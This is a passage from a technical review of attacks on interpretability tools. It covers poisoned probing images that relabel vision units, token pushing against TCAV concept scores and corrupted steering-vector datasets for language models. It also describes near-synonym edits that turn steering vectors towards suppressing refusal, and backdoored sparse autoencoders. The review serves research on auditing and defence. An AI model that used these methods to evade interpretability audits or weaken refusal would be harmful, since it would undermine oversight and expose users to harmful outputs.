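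The published percentages also suggest that only some of the units were attacked. In the last layer of VGG16, which has 512 units, every attack success rate matches a whole number of units out of 51 (96.08% is 49/51 and 49.02% is 25/51). The rates for the other VGG16 layers fit samples of 43 to 49 units, and most of those for ResNet-50 fit samples of 60 to 105. These sample sizes are inferred from the fractions, since the paper doesn't state how many units it tested. If the 51 units were a random sample, the success rate for the whole layer would probably be between 87% and 99% for changing a unit's label to any new one, and between 36% and 62% for changing it to a chosen one. A sample of this size supports the broad conclusion, but is too small for minor differences between layers to be informative.

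The noise figures, by contrast, seem to cover all 512 units, since the smallest percentage in the tables is 0.195%, or one unit in 512. Noise doesn't depend on the unit, so a single noisy set can serve for the whole layer. The paper therefore shows one altered set changing many labels at once, but only with noise on every image. At a standard deviation of 0.02, 6% or 28.7% of the labels in that layer changed.

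An attacker who combined the altered images for many units would probably exceed the 10% limit. If each of 50 units needed changes to 4% of the images, as the bus unit did, and these were spread at random, about 87% of the set would be altered. In practice the total would be lower because the same pictures often contain several of the relevant concepts, but the changes for different units would then have to share a single image's perturbation budget. Srivastava and colleagues report no test of this, and there appears to be no public code for the attack.

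*Line of Sight* (2025) describes small changes to images that made a vision-language model give a different answer. The changes usually altered hundreds of features of a sparse autoencoder, and the features that changed most seemed random and unrelated to the new answer. If poisoned probing images behave similarly, a set made to change one unit's label may well change other units' labels too, in ways the attacker didn't choose.

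*Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2023) describes an attack that relabels a network's channels by adjusting its weights until different images activate them most strongly. For one channel, the attack replaced all the top images and lowered accuracy by 0.04%. When applied to every channel in a layer at once, it replaced nearly all of the top five images for the channels shown, though lower layers were again harder to attack. Changing weights has an advantage here because each channel has its own filter to adjust, whereas someone who edits the probing set has to change all the units' activations through the same pixels.

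This limitation matters less to an attacker who wants to hide a single embarrassing unit, because the single-unit attack is enough and the 96% figure applies. Making a whole audit meaningless would require the combined attack, and there is no evidence yet that it works.

### Whether people can see the changes

Srivastava and colleagues call their changes imperceptible. As support, they cite the small budgets and publish pictures of altered images, which look unchanged to them even with random noise of 0.05. They didn't ask anyone else to look for the changes. Researchers studying other attacks did, and their results differ on whether people can see changes within budgets of this size.

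The most useful comparison is a survey of 330 people in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025). Each person judged whether each of 50 bird pictures had been altered. The pictures were ten originals and four altered versions of each, with budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People did poorly at the two smallest budgets, but they spotted the alteration more often than not at 4/255 and more than 80% of the time at 8/255.

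The 96% figure from 2023 uses changes of 4/255, which people in this survey usually noticed. At 2/255, which they usually didn't notice, the attack still changed the labels of 71% of the tested units in VGG16's last layer and 79% in the last stage of ResNet-50. But it produced a chosen label in only 8% and 3% of cases, respectively. On this evidence, an attacker whose changes must be hard to see can usually remove a label but can seldom choose its replacement. The bus-to-bed change needed 3/255, which the survey didn't include.

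*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) found much lower detection rates. Participants had to sort 25 altered pictures from 25 clean ones. They identified 27.4% of the altered pictures at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255, a budget well above any in the 2023 attack.

Differences in the design of the two studies may explain some of the gap. Redgrave and Czajka showed each person several versions of the same picture, which allowed comparison, and first showed an example of a heavily altered one. The attacks also differed, which seems to matter a great deal. In a second test in the 2026 study, with all images at 16/255, participants picked out 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% from two others. Since the budget was the same, it can't by itself determine whether a change is visible. None of these studies used images from an attack on unit labels,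 and such an attack might leave more or less visible patterns.

In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared originals and altered copies side by side and rated the difference from 1 (imperceptible) to 3 (perceptible and annoying). Average ratings stayed below 2 for budgets up to 8/255 and rose above 2.5 at 16/255. An average just under 2 would mean that most people saw a difference but didn't mind it, so these ratings don't show that the changes were invisible. Differences are also easiest to see side by side, and someone checking a probing set may have no original to compare it with.

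A change of 8/255 can even alter what people see in a picture. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes an attacked image of a house that human observers overwhelmingly took for a road, and one of a sea that they consistently took for a mountain. The attack targeted an unusual kind of classifier that combines several resolutions, so this may be rare with ordinary networks.

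Someone inspecting a probing set would face a harder task than the participants in these studies, because most of the pictures are clean. In the 2026 study at 8/255, people wrongly marked about 7% of the clean pictures as altered. In the bus example, 2,532 of 63,296 images were poisoned. An inspector with the same error rates as the people in the 2026 study would correctly mark about 690 images in that set and wrongly mark about 4,190, so only one in seven of the marked images would be poisoned. Redgrave and Czajka's detection rate at that budget would give a much better result, but a similar rate of false alarms would still produce twice as many wrong marks as right ones.

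### Newer networks and labelling methods

The 2023 percentages describe two convolutional networks and two labelling methods. Many image models since then have been vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. Newer labelling methods often use CLIP in place of annotated images. No one appears to have published a repeat of the attack on vision transformers or on CLIP-based labelling, although *From Colors to Classes* (2025) applies one such labelling method, CLIP-Dissect, to several vision transformers.

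There are reasons to expect that CLIP-Dissect is vulnerable. Oikarinen and Weng designed it to accept any collection of images, including unlabelled ones from the internet, so there may be no trusted copy to compare a suspicious set against. The method also sends each probing image through both the network under study and CLIP, so an attacker could leave the unit's activations alone and alter CLIP's ratings, making pictures of buses score highly for "bed". In *From Colors to Classes*, the label depends on the images that activate a unit most, so a few images should again have a large influence. These expectations are based on how the method works, and an experiment might reveal obstacles. For example, the same small change may have to influence both networks at once.

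In the nearest recent experiment, *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) tests three concept bottleneck models on corrupted images. These models use CLIP to score an image for a list of named concepts, then classify it from those scores alone, which are supposed to explain the decision. The corruption left the direction of CLIP's overall summary of the image largely intact but almost completely reordered the concept scores. The models still produced explanations, with nothing to indicate that these were unreliable. CLIP-Dissect also relies on CLIP's ratings of pictures against words, so it may have the same weakness. But the experiment tested explanations of single images, the corruption wasn't designed to produce a particular label, and the result comes from one version of CLIP.

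Newer methods also give attackers more targets. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) presents a method whose labels can combine several concepts and whose masks come from a segmentation model. According to its discussion of risks, someone could subtly alter those masks and distort the explanations without users noticing. The paper leaves experiments on such attacks to future work.

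## Experiments on the example images that define a concept

A unit's label depends on tens of thousands of probing images, but analysts often define a concept with a few dozen. Brown and Kvinge attacked a set of a few dozen example images in 2021, two years before the experiments on unit labels. Their main target was TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), the method Kim and colleagues introduced concept vectors for.

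### How TCAV scores a concept

A network may have a clear direction for "striped" in one of its layers and still not use it to classify zebras. TCAV tests whether moving the network's activations on a zebra picture slightly in that direction would raise the output for "zebra".

Write $h_k$ for the part of the network that turns the layer's activations into the output for class $k$. The sensitivity of that output to the concept, at picture $x$, is

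$$S_k(x) = \nabla h_k(a(x)) \cdot v$$

For each unit, the gradient gives the rate at which the output rises with that unit's activation. In the earlier example of a two-unit layer, the vector for "striped" was (2, 0). If the gradient at some zebra picture is (0.5, −0.3), the sensitivity is 2 × 0.5 + 0 × (−0.3) = 1. This is positive, so stripes count in favour of "zebra" at this picture.

The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures with a positive sensitivity:

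$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_k(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

Here $X_k$ is the set of zebra pictures. If 80 out of 100 have a positive sensitivity, the score is 0.8. A score near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent influence, and a score near 0 means it makes the class less likely.

On clean images the scores can be quite accurate. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures with captions written into them, then removed the captions to measure how much each network had relied on them. The TCAV scores closely matched these measurements. In ordinary image classifiers, they found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". They also found that a network for grading diabetic eye disease gave weight, for the mildest grade, to a sign that doctors associate with a more severe grade. The doctor they consulted wanted to tell the model to give that sign less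 weight. People may therefore act on these scores, which gives an attacker a reason to change them.

A set of random pictures also produces a vector with some score. To screen out scores that arise by chance, Kim and colleagues train many vectors, typically 500, each against a different set of random images. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, and the test correctly rejected it.

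Captum's *Concept-based Interpretability*, the documentation of a software library for explaining networks, also gives a version of the score that takes account of size:

$$\mathrm{magnitude\ score} = \frac{\sum_x \max(S_k(x), 0)}{\sum_x |S_k(x)|}$$

The two versions can give different scores for the same sensitivities. If the sensitivities are 1.0, 0.3, 0.2 and −1.5, three out of four are positive, so the original score is 0.75. The positive ones add up to 1.5 and the absolute values of all four add up to 3.0, so the magnitude score is 0.5. Brown and Kvinge used Captum and report magnitude scores, so their numbers aren't directly comparable with those of Kim and colleagues.

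### Token pushing

Brown and Kvinge call their attack token pushing, the tokens being the concept images. For each image, the attacker looks for a small change that moves the network's activations towards a chosen point $m$:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \|a(x+\delta) - m\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

An attacker who wants to hide a concept sets $m$ to the average of the activations for a set of unrelated images. To make an irrelevant concept look important, the attacker instead uses the average for images of a concept that is important.

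This is easier than changing a unit's label. The distance changes smoothly with the pixels, so gradients are informative from the start, and the attacker needs no masks and no stand-in for a ranking. The formula doesn't include the class, so an attacker who pulls pictures of stripes towards unrelated pictures will presumably distort the "striped" score for tigers as well as zebras, though perhaps not by the same amount.

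In the zebra experiment, Brown and Kvinge altered all 40 concept images, with a budget of 8/255, and compared them with 70 sets of negatives (images without the concept). The scores fell from between 0.66 and 0.90 on clean images to between 0.17 and 0.44 after the attack. By the magnitude score, positive sensitivities outweighed negative ones by a factor of between two and nine before the attack, but negative ones were larger in every case afterwards. An analyst who looked only at the poisoned scores would conclude that stripes make this network less likely to classify an image as a zebra.

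The t-test would probably not have detected the attack. It checks whether a score holds up when the random images change, but every run uses the same 40 concept images, so the attack affects every run. For example, if 70 vectors had an average score of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the t statistic would be about −17, which is overwhelming evidence by the test's standard. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* recommends averaging over several runs to get stable TCAV scores. This helps with random variation but does not reduce an error that all the runs share.

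The budget is rather large, and people in the survey by Redgrave and Czajka usually noticed changes of that size. A careful person could also check 40 pictures one by one, which is impractical with 63,296. The zebra result shows how much an attacker can control the score, but for these reasons it is weaker evidence that the attack would go unnoticed.

The altered images also distorted the results of a form of feature visualisation, a technique that generates a picture to show what some part of a network responds to. This form uses concept images to select which aspect of the response to draw, so it has the same weakness as TCAV. Brown and Kvinge's measurements confirmed that the generated pictures had changed.

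The attack also transferred to two other networks, MobileNetV2 (a small convolutional network) and a vision transformer. Its success on the transformer is more surprising, because the transformer's layers are organised quite differently. If such transfer is common, someone who poisons a published concept set could mislead analysts who study networks the attacker has never seen.

### What a smaller share of altered images could do

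Brown and Kvinge altered every concept image, so their experiment doesn't show what happens if an attacker can alter only one in ten. The number of images was small, however. Altering 40 was enough, compared with 2,532 for the "bus" unit, because all 70 comparisons used the same 40. Concept sets are also easy to reuse. For example, the experiments on combining layers described below used concept images from Broden, 50 for each concept.

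For smaller shares there is a simple formula, at least when the concept vector is a difference of means. Suppose the attacker alters a share $p$ of the concept examples, and write $d_j$ for the resulting change in the activations of example $j$, which is zero if the attacker left it alone. Then

$$v' = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(a(x_j^{+}) + d_j\right) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} a(x_k^{-}) = v + p\,\bar{d}$$

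where $\bar{d}$ is the average displacement of the altered examples and $m$ is again the number of negatives. The vector moves by $p$ times that average. Altering a share $p$ of the negatives moves the vector by $-p\,\bar{d}$, by the same argument.

The formula also covers some other methods. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, prove that the recent alternative FastCAV always points in the same direction as the difference of means. They also show that ridge regression, a common way to fit a linear classifier, gives nearly the same direction when the two sets are the same size and the fit strongly penalizes large weights. Other classifiers behave differently. A support vector machine, for instance, depends mainly on the examples nearest its boundary, so a few well-placed ones could have more influence than their share suggests.

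*A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI* (2026) uses the difference of means to find which landscape features matter to models that predict where species live. One reason it gives is that this method is less sensitive to noise in the concept sets. That helps with scattered errors but not with token pushing, which moves all the images towards one point. The same limitation would apply to vectors for steering language models when they are computed as a difference of means.

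#### Hiding a concept

The formula makes the zebra result look slightly puzzling. Suppose each altered image moves a fraction $r$ of the way to the centre of the analyst's negatives, and that the altered images are typical of the concept set. The average displacement is then $-r v$, and the poisoned vector is

$$v' = (1 - pr)\,v$$

This vector is shorter but has the same direction. All the sensitivities shrink by the same factor, which changes neither the original score nor Captum's. Even altering every image would leave both scores unchanged unless the vector shrank to zero. Yet the measured scores fell well below 0.5, so a straight pull towards the centre can't be the whole explanation.

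The difference has at least two possible explanations. The pixel budget probably doesn't allow the activations to move straight to the centre, and any sideways movement that the images have in common will turn the vector. A trained classifier, as in the original version of TCAV, might also perform poorly here, because once the two sets nearly coincide it has to separate them by whatever small differences remain, and these may have nothing to do with stripes. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. If the classifier is mostly responsible, a difference of means would give more protection than the 2021 results suggest.

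#### Faking a concept

An attacker who wants to make "dotted" important for zebras can pull the dotted images towards the centre of the striped ones. Writing $q$ for the product $pr$, the same algebra gives

$$v' = (1 - q)\,v_{\mathrm{dotted}} + q\,v_{\mathrm{striped}}$$

The poisoned vector is a mixture of the two unpoisoned vectors, and each picture's sensitivity to it is likewise a mixture of its sensitivities to those two. As $q$ increases, the vector changes gradually, but the TCAV score moves in jumps because the sensitivities of the zebra pictures change sign at different values of $q$. Here is an invented example with five pictures.

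| Zebra picture | Sensitivity to "dotted" | Sensitivity to "striped" | Vote turns positive when $q$ passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 3.0 | already positive |
| B | −0.2 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| C | −1.0 | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| D | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| E | −3.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

Without the attack, the score for "dotted" is 0.2, since only picture A has a positive sensitivity. With $q$ at 0.25, the score is 0.6, and an analyst would conclude that dots count in favour of "zebra". If each altered image gets halfway to its target, the attacker needs to alter half of the set to achieve this. In practice, the share depends on how strongly the network relies on the borrowed concept and how far the pixel budget lets the images move.

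Picture B's vote is the easiest to flip because its sensitivity was close to zero. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) regard this jump at zero as a fundamental flaw of the score, even without an attacker. They show that when a concept is really neutral, the vote remains equally likely to go either way, however many examples the analyst collects. Their replacement gives each picture a value between 0 and 1, based on the ratio of its sensitivity to its sampling error. A sensitivity of a tenth of a standard error counts as 0.54, instead of 1 under the original score.

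This would probably take away an attacker's easiest gains. But the sampling error reflects how much the examples differ from each other, and an attack that shifts them all in the same way may hardly change it. If poisoning pushes a sensitivity to three standard errors above zero, the smooth version counts it as 0.999.

### The examples without the concept

In a difference of means, the negative examples carry as much weight as the concept images, though they get less attention. Schnoor and colleagues (2025) point out that the choice of negatives is rather arbitrary, since anything without the concept will do, even pure noise. They think earlier work has largely overlooked how much the results depend on this choice.

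An attacker may not need to perturb any images. If the striped images are fabrics photographed indoors and the negatives are landscapes, the difference between the averages will include "indoors" and "cloth" as well as "striped". Whoever picks the negatives can therefore change the vector's direction using unaltered photographs.

In *Adversarial TCAV*, Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020) had already measured how much the random choice matters. They built a vector for "tail" in VGG16 and used it to retrieve pictures of cats from a test set, repeating the procedure with 50 random seeds. The share of cat pictures it found varied from 18% to 86%. The experiment measured retrieval rather than TCAV scores, and the variation came from chance rather than an attack, but someone who could choose the seed would have had considerable control over the result.

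Despite its title, that paper is about improving concept vectors. One of its remedies makes small gradient-based changes to both sets of images to push them further apart. With "fins" as the concept, average recall of shark pictures in VGG16 rose from 18% to 77%. The remedy also averages several classifiers, so the altered images may not account for all of the improvement. Still, the result suggests that deliberate small edits, made with much the same technique as token pushing, can strengthen a concept vector as well as corrupt it.

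Schnoor and colleagues then test their own attack on a ResNet-18 network that classifies small photographs into ten classes. For each of three classes, the attacker chooses whether to raise or lower the concept's score. An optimiser then searches for a concept vector that gives as many pictures as possible a sensitivity of the chosen sign. It uses a smooth approximation of this count, because the count itself has no useful gradient. Two sets of choices shifted the distributions of sensitivities in different ways.

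This attack acts in activation space, not on images. It shows that some vectors would give the attacker the desired scores, and Schnoor and colleagues describe it as a worst case. A real attacker would still have to find images that produce such a vector, and these may not exist if the pixels can change only slightly. Token pushing shows that altered pixels can move activations a long way, but it moves them towards the centre of real images' activations, which may be easier to reach than a point chosen by an optimiser.

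The dilution formula also limits attacks that perturb the negatives. Analysts often draw the negatives at random from a large collection, and draw again for each run. An attacker who alters a share $p$ of that collection would shift each set's average by about $p\,\bar{d}$, so a noticeable effect would require altering a large part of the collection. The concept images are much easier to target because there are few of them and they stay the same in every run.

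### Combining the layers

Analysts normally compute a separate concept vector for each layer, and the resulting TCAV scores can differ a lot between layers. He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, report that "dotted" had an average score of 0.46 for zebras across the layers of GoogLeNet, with a standard deviation of 0.22. Their method combines the layers' vectors into one global concept vector. Autoencoders first compress the vectors to a common size. A second network then learns to bring each concept's vectors from different layers closer together, and a third merges them. The method converts the global vector back into a vector for each layer and computes TCAV scores as usual. This cut the standard deviation for "dotted" to 0.02.

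He and colleagues then tried token pushing on it, so their experiment is also a useful outside test of the attack. They altered the "dotted" images so that their activations in the layer mixed5a moved towards those of the "striped" images.

| TCAV score of "dotted" for zebras | Attacked layer, before | Attacked layer, after | Average over layers, before | Average over layers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
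| Separate vector for each layer | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Combined vector | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

Without protection, a concept that had been close to neutral in that layer became one that counted in favour of "zebra" in almost every picture. This real data shows the same effect as the earlier invented example, but the change is larger. With the combined vector, the score in the attacked layer stayed just below 0.5, and the average over all the layers rose by 43%, compared with 62% for separate vectors.

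The protection is partial, and the averages help explain why. With separate vectors, the average score rose by 0.29. The attacked layer rose by 0.44, which would add at most 0.22 to the average even if there were only two layers, so images altered against one layer must also have changed the scores in others. With the combined vector, the average rose by 0.16 and the attacked layer by only 0.11, so the other layers rose more, on average, than the attacked one. Combining layers therefore seems to spread the disruption across them, so that no single layer gets its full force. He and colleagues argue instead that it keeps a local disruption from spreading.

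Despite the remaining damage, an analyst who only wants the most important concept would still get the right answer, but the order of the other concepts can change. With combined vectors, the average scores on clean images were 0.70 for "striped" and 0.50 for "zigzagged", so the poisoned "dotted", at 0.53, moved above "zigzagged" but stayed below "striped". With separate vectors, "dotted" reached 0.75, only just below the 0.78 for "striped".

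A small change in scores under attack isn't enough to recommend a method. When He and colleagues removed the term in the training objective that keeps the combined vector faithful to the originals, the scores collapsed to about 0.5 in every layer. A method like that would resist any attack, because its scores would no longer depend on the concept. The full method is better because it still separates stripes from dots on clean images.

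The case study covers one concept, one class, one network and one attacked layer, so the drop from 62% to 43% is at best a rough indication of the protection. The attack also didn't account for the defence. An attacker who knew that the analyst combined the layers could push the images towards the "striped" centre in all of them at once. The attacker would have to reduce the distances in all the layers within the same limit on pixel changes, which might weaken the attack. But pushing the images in one layer already moved them in the attacker's favour in the others, so the goals for the different layers may not conflict very much.

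## Experiments on example sets for language models

Researchers can also add a concept vector to a language model's activations to change its output, which they call steering. They compute the vector from written examples, so anyone who can edit the examples can change the vector without touching the model, as with the pictures in a TCAV concept set.

Each pair of examples has one prompt and two responses, one that shows a behaviour, such as flattering the user, and one that doesn't. The researcher runs the model on both and records one layer's activations for each. The steering vector $v$ is again a difference of means, the average activation for the responses that show the behaviour minus the average for those that don't. When the model later answers a question, the researcher replaces the layer's activations $h$ with $h + \alpha v$. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 typically induces the behaviour,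 and setting it to −1 removes it.

Unlike a poisoned probing set, a poisoned steering vector changes the model's behaviour. Halving a steering vector halves the change it makes to the activations, so the vector's length also matters, whereas in TCAV it does not.

### Three kinds of corruption

In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) measured how much bad data a steering vector can tolerate. They replaced or swapped whole examples without trying to hide the changes, so their experiment shows how sensitive the vector is to its data, but not whether a reader would notice the corruption.

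The researchers used three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters (from the Llama, Mistral and OLMo families) and six behaviours: coordinating with other AI systems, preferring immediate rewards, seeking power, seeking wealth, preserving itself and resisting correction. Each behaviour had 1,000 pairs, 800 to compute the vector and 200 to test it. The test score measured how much more highly the model rated the answer that showed the behaviour than the one that didn't. The researchers chose $\alpha$ on clean data and kept it fixed while corrupting up to 40% of the pairs in three ways.

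- Random corruption replaced the text with strings of random characters of similar length.
- Mislabelling swapped the two responses in a pair.
- Coordinated corruption replaced pairs with pairs for another of the six behaviours.

Steering was mostly robust to all three types of corruption up to a level of 10–20%. Random text had little effect even beyond that. Mislabelling weakened steering considerably above 20%, and coordinated corruption had the strongest effects because it could also add the second behaviour.

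The dilution formula from the previous section predicts most of this. Here $p$ is the corrupted share and $w$ is the steering vector of the injected behaviour. Random text moves both averages towards the same point, so it adds nothing to their difference. A swapped pair contributes its difference with the sign reversed. The table gives the strength that should remain in the intended direction, as a fraction of the clean vector's strength, if $v$ and $w$ are equally long. The two cosines come from Anderson and colleagues' measurements between behaviours (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite one).

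| Corruption | New vector | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | $(1-p)v$ | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Swapped responses | $(1-2p)v$ | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Another behaviour, cosine −0.67 | $(1-p)v + pw$ | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Another behaviour, cosine 0.80 | $(1-p)v + pw$ | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The measured vectors behaved this way. Random text shortened the vector, and swapped responses shortened it much more, but neither changed its direction much. Only coordinated corruption changed its direction systematically. A loss of length is easier to correct than a change of direction, because a researcher can increase $\alpha$ to compensate. With 20% of the pairs swapped, multiplying $\alpha$ by about 1.7 should restore the original strength.

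The formula contains no threshold, so the 10–20% range is probably where a gradual loss becomes noticeable, and treating it as a safe limit would be a mistake.

#### Adding a second behaviour

The clearest cases involved behaviours whose vectors point in roughly opposite directions. When Anderson and colleagues mixed pairs for resisting correction into the set for coordinating with other AIs (cosine −0.67), the smaller Llama model coordinated less and resisted correction more. Resistance may have risen partly because the corrupted vector suppressed it less. The clean vector pushes against resisting correction with 0.67 of its strength, and by the same arithmetic this push would fall to about zero at 40% corruption. In the two larger models, the same mixture weakened coordination but did not raise the score for resisting correction. Anderson and colleagues describe such exceptions as rare.

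With similar behaviours, such as coordinating with other AIs and seeking power (cosine 0.80), the changes were smaller. Corruption sometimes improved the intended behaviour, but it still produced a clear bias towards the injected one. This may be the more worrying result in practice, because someone who checks only that the vector produces the intended behaviour would find nothing wrong. A test of general knowledge wouldn't reveal the corruption either, since scores on 100 questions barely changed.

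### A mean that resists outliers

If the damage comes from two corrupted averages, a better average might repair it. Anderson and colleagues replaced the ordinary mean with an estimator that Lee and Valiant published in 2022. This estimator roughly locates the centre of the data, then averages again with less weight on points far from that centre. For example, if nine points lie at 1 and one lies at 11, the ordinary mean is 2, while a version of the estimator that discards the farthest tenth of the points returns 1.

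The estimator worked well against the simpler kinds of corruption. When up to 30% of the data was corrupted with random text, steering was indistinguishable from steering with clean data. With swapped responses, steering came close to the clean result except at 40% corruption, mainly because the estimator restored the vector's length. The estimator also removed most of the effect of injecting an opposite behaviour, and it changed almost nothing when the data were clean.

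The robust estimator was less reliable when the injected behaviour resembled the intended one. The injected examples then lie among the genuine ones, and the estimator may give less weight to the genuine examples instead. When Anderson and colleagues mixed power-seeking pairs into the wealth-seeking set, the robust vector was closer to power-seeking than the ordinary mean was. In most such cases the estimator still reduced the injected behaviour, though it often somewhat weakened the intended one too.

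Other robust estimators helped little. Anderson and colleagues tried coordinate-wise pruning, the median of means, which averages the data in groups and takes the median of the results, and quantum entropy scoring, which finds directions with too much spread and removes the points that cause it. Most gave nearly the same vector as the ordinary mean, and entropy scoring often found no outliers at all. These methods generally assume that the good data follow a bell-shaped distribution and that there are far more examples than dimensions. Steering data don't fit the first assumption well, and 800 examples in up to 4,096 dimensions clearly violate the second.

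Corruption did about as much damage with a larger set of 8,068 training pairs, and the Lee–Valiant estimator still repaired only part of it.

The ranking of the estimators also depends on the data. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) reports almost the reverse order on artificial data. With 500 points in 500 dimensions, a tenth of them corrupted, a modified form of entropy scoring cut the error from 2.47 to 1.04, about what clean data would give. A simplified Lee–Valiant estimator did much worse when the outliers formed a tight cluster at the same distance from the centre as ordinary points, because distance alone could not identify them. An attacker who expects this defence could look for examples with that property. The injected examples in the steering experiments were ordinary data for other behaviours and were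 not chosen to evade the estimator.

Several of these methods also require a guess at what share of the data is corrupted. Anderson and Phillips used the true share in most of their tests, and Anderson and colleagues followed their default settings, but a defender wouldn't know the true share. Guessing too low may leave outliers in, and guessing too high made the simplified Lee–Valiant estimator noticeably less accurate on clean data.

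### Small edits to the pairs

An attacker can corrupt a steering set without replacing whole examples. In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) changed only 4–6% of the tokens (the words or word fragments that a model reads), mostly to near-synonyms such as "describe" for "write". Each set had 20 pairs and was meant to steer a model towards something harmless, such as answering in Spanish or in lower-case letters. The edits turned the resulting vector partly towards a direction that makes the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

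This method resembles token pushing on images much more closely than the experiments of Anderson and colleagues do, because it relies on many small shifts in the same direction. The clean vectors were almost perpendicular to the direction that suppresses refusal, with cosines no larger than 0.10. After about 120 edits across 40 texts, the cosines were between 0.22 and 0.59.

The experiments covered two models and four harmless attributes, giving eight test cases. The models complied with 20–55% of harmful requests with the poisoned vectors, compared with less than 11% in seven of the eight cases with clean vectors. In six cases, the advertised effect stayed within 7 percentage points of its clean level, so a user who tried the poisoned vector on ordinary prompts would have seen the effect they expected.

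Recomputing the vector from the published texts doesn't reveal the attack, because those texts do produce that vector. Many users couldn't even verify that the files were the originals, because Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found no digital signatures or hash checks in the eight steering libraries they audited for *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*.

Subtracting the part of the vector that points towards suppressing refusal removed about 82% of the added compliance on average and hardly affected the advertised behaviour. This defence requires knowing which direction to protect. Aidakhmetov and colleagues attacked only refusal, so their results don't show how well an attacker could add some other behaviour that nobody thinks to check.

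### Sparse autoencoders and single inputs

A steering set is small enough for a researcher to read in an afternoon. The labels of a sparse autoencoder's features come from much larger collections of text, so they are more like unit labels.

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, and a sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. Its encoder turns a layer's activations $h$ into a much longer list $z$, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from that list:

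$$z = \phi(W_{\mathrm{enc}} h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}} z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The function $\phi$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero. Each entry is a feature, and researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one concept. To explain how the model processed a text, they list the features active on that text, with their labels.

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* tests whether a tiny edit to a text can change the list of concepts that a sparse autoencoder finds in it. The edits affect only the text being explained, not the corpus used to label the concepts.

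Each attack replaced or added one token, usually in a text of 5 to 30 tokens. In the main experiment, on a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, only about 20–30% of the original top features remained after the attack. Attacks designed to imitate an unrelated text nearly doubled the overlap with that text's features. Attacks on individual features changed over 60% of those selected, and about 90% when the aim was to switch them off. They consistently failed to switch on the features with the lowest activations, many of which are probably dead (no input activates them).

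Substituting an ordinary synonym, chosen by another language model without optimisation, also reduced the overlap of top features by about 30%. But it changed none of the selected individual features, so the successful attacks on those features depended on searching for an effective token.

The study also tested whether the language model's own activations had changed. Simple classifiers trained on those activations could still detect properties such as whether a text was harmful or about business news, and their miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. These properties are coarse, though, so a token could change a sentence's meaning in other ways and still leave it recognisable as business news.

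Later results suggest that such changes do occur. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested five families of models by replacing words in the input with synonyms and comparing the top 20 features before and after. With one word replaced, the average overlap was 0.37 in GPT-2's autoencoder, or about 11 shared features out of 20, and 0.78 in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, or about 17 or 18. Paraphrasing the whole sentence reduced these figures to 0.13 and 0.54. But the underlying model also changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the one-word edits, so some of the new features may correctly reflect a change in what the model was doing.

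Ladner and Althoff then retrained the GPT-2 autoencoder to follow the model more closely on altered inputs. This lowered the upper bound on the error by about 90%, but they could still guarantee survival under attack for only two or three of the top 20 features. They attribute the low number mostly to the model's own instability. If they are right, a better autoencoder can't fully solve the problem.

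### The text behind feature labels

No one appears to have published an experiment that poisons the text used to label a language model's features, though several recent studies come close. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) altered an autoencoder's decoder so that a model with the autoencoder inserted added unrequested code to its answers. The attack left the encoder unchanged, so each feature still responds the same way to the same activations, and its label would presumably stay the same. The paper describes earlier work as mainly attacking an autoencoder's inputs or using its features to steer a model.

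The labelling procedure looks vulnerable because it resembles MILAN's. A program runs the model on a corpus and collects passages that activate a feature, and a second language model reads them and writes a description. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), the second model is given 40 passages of 32 tokens. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses ten documents that activate the feature and ten that don't. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) found that the scores of such descriptions vary even between clean corpora. It used 10,000 passages of 32 tokens, and 40 passages would be 0.4% of a corpus that size.

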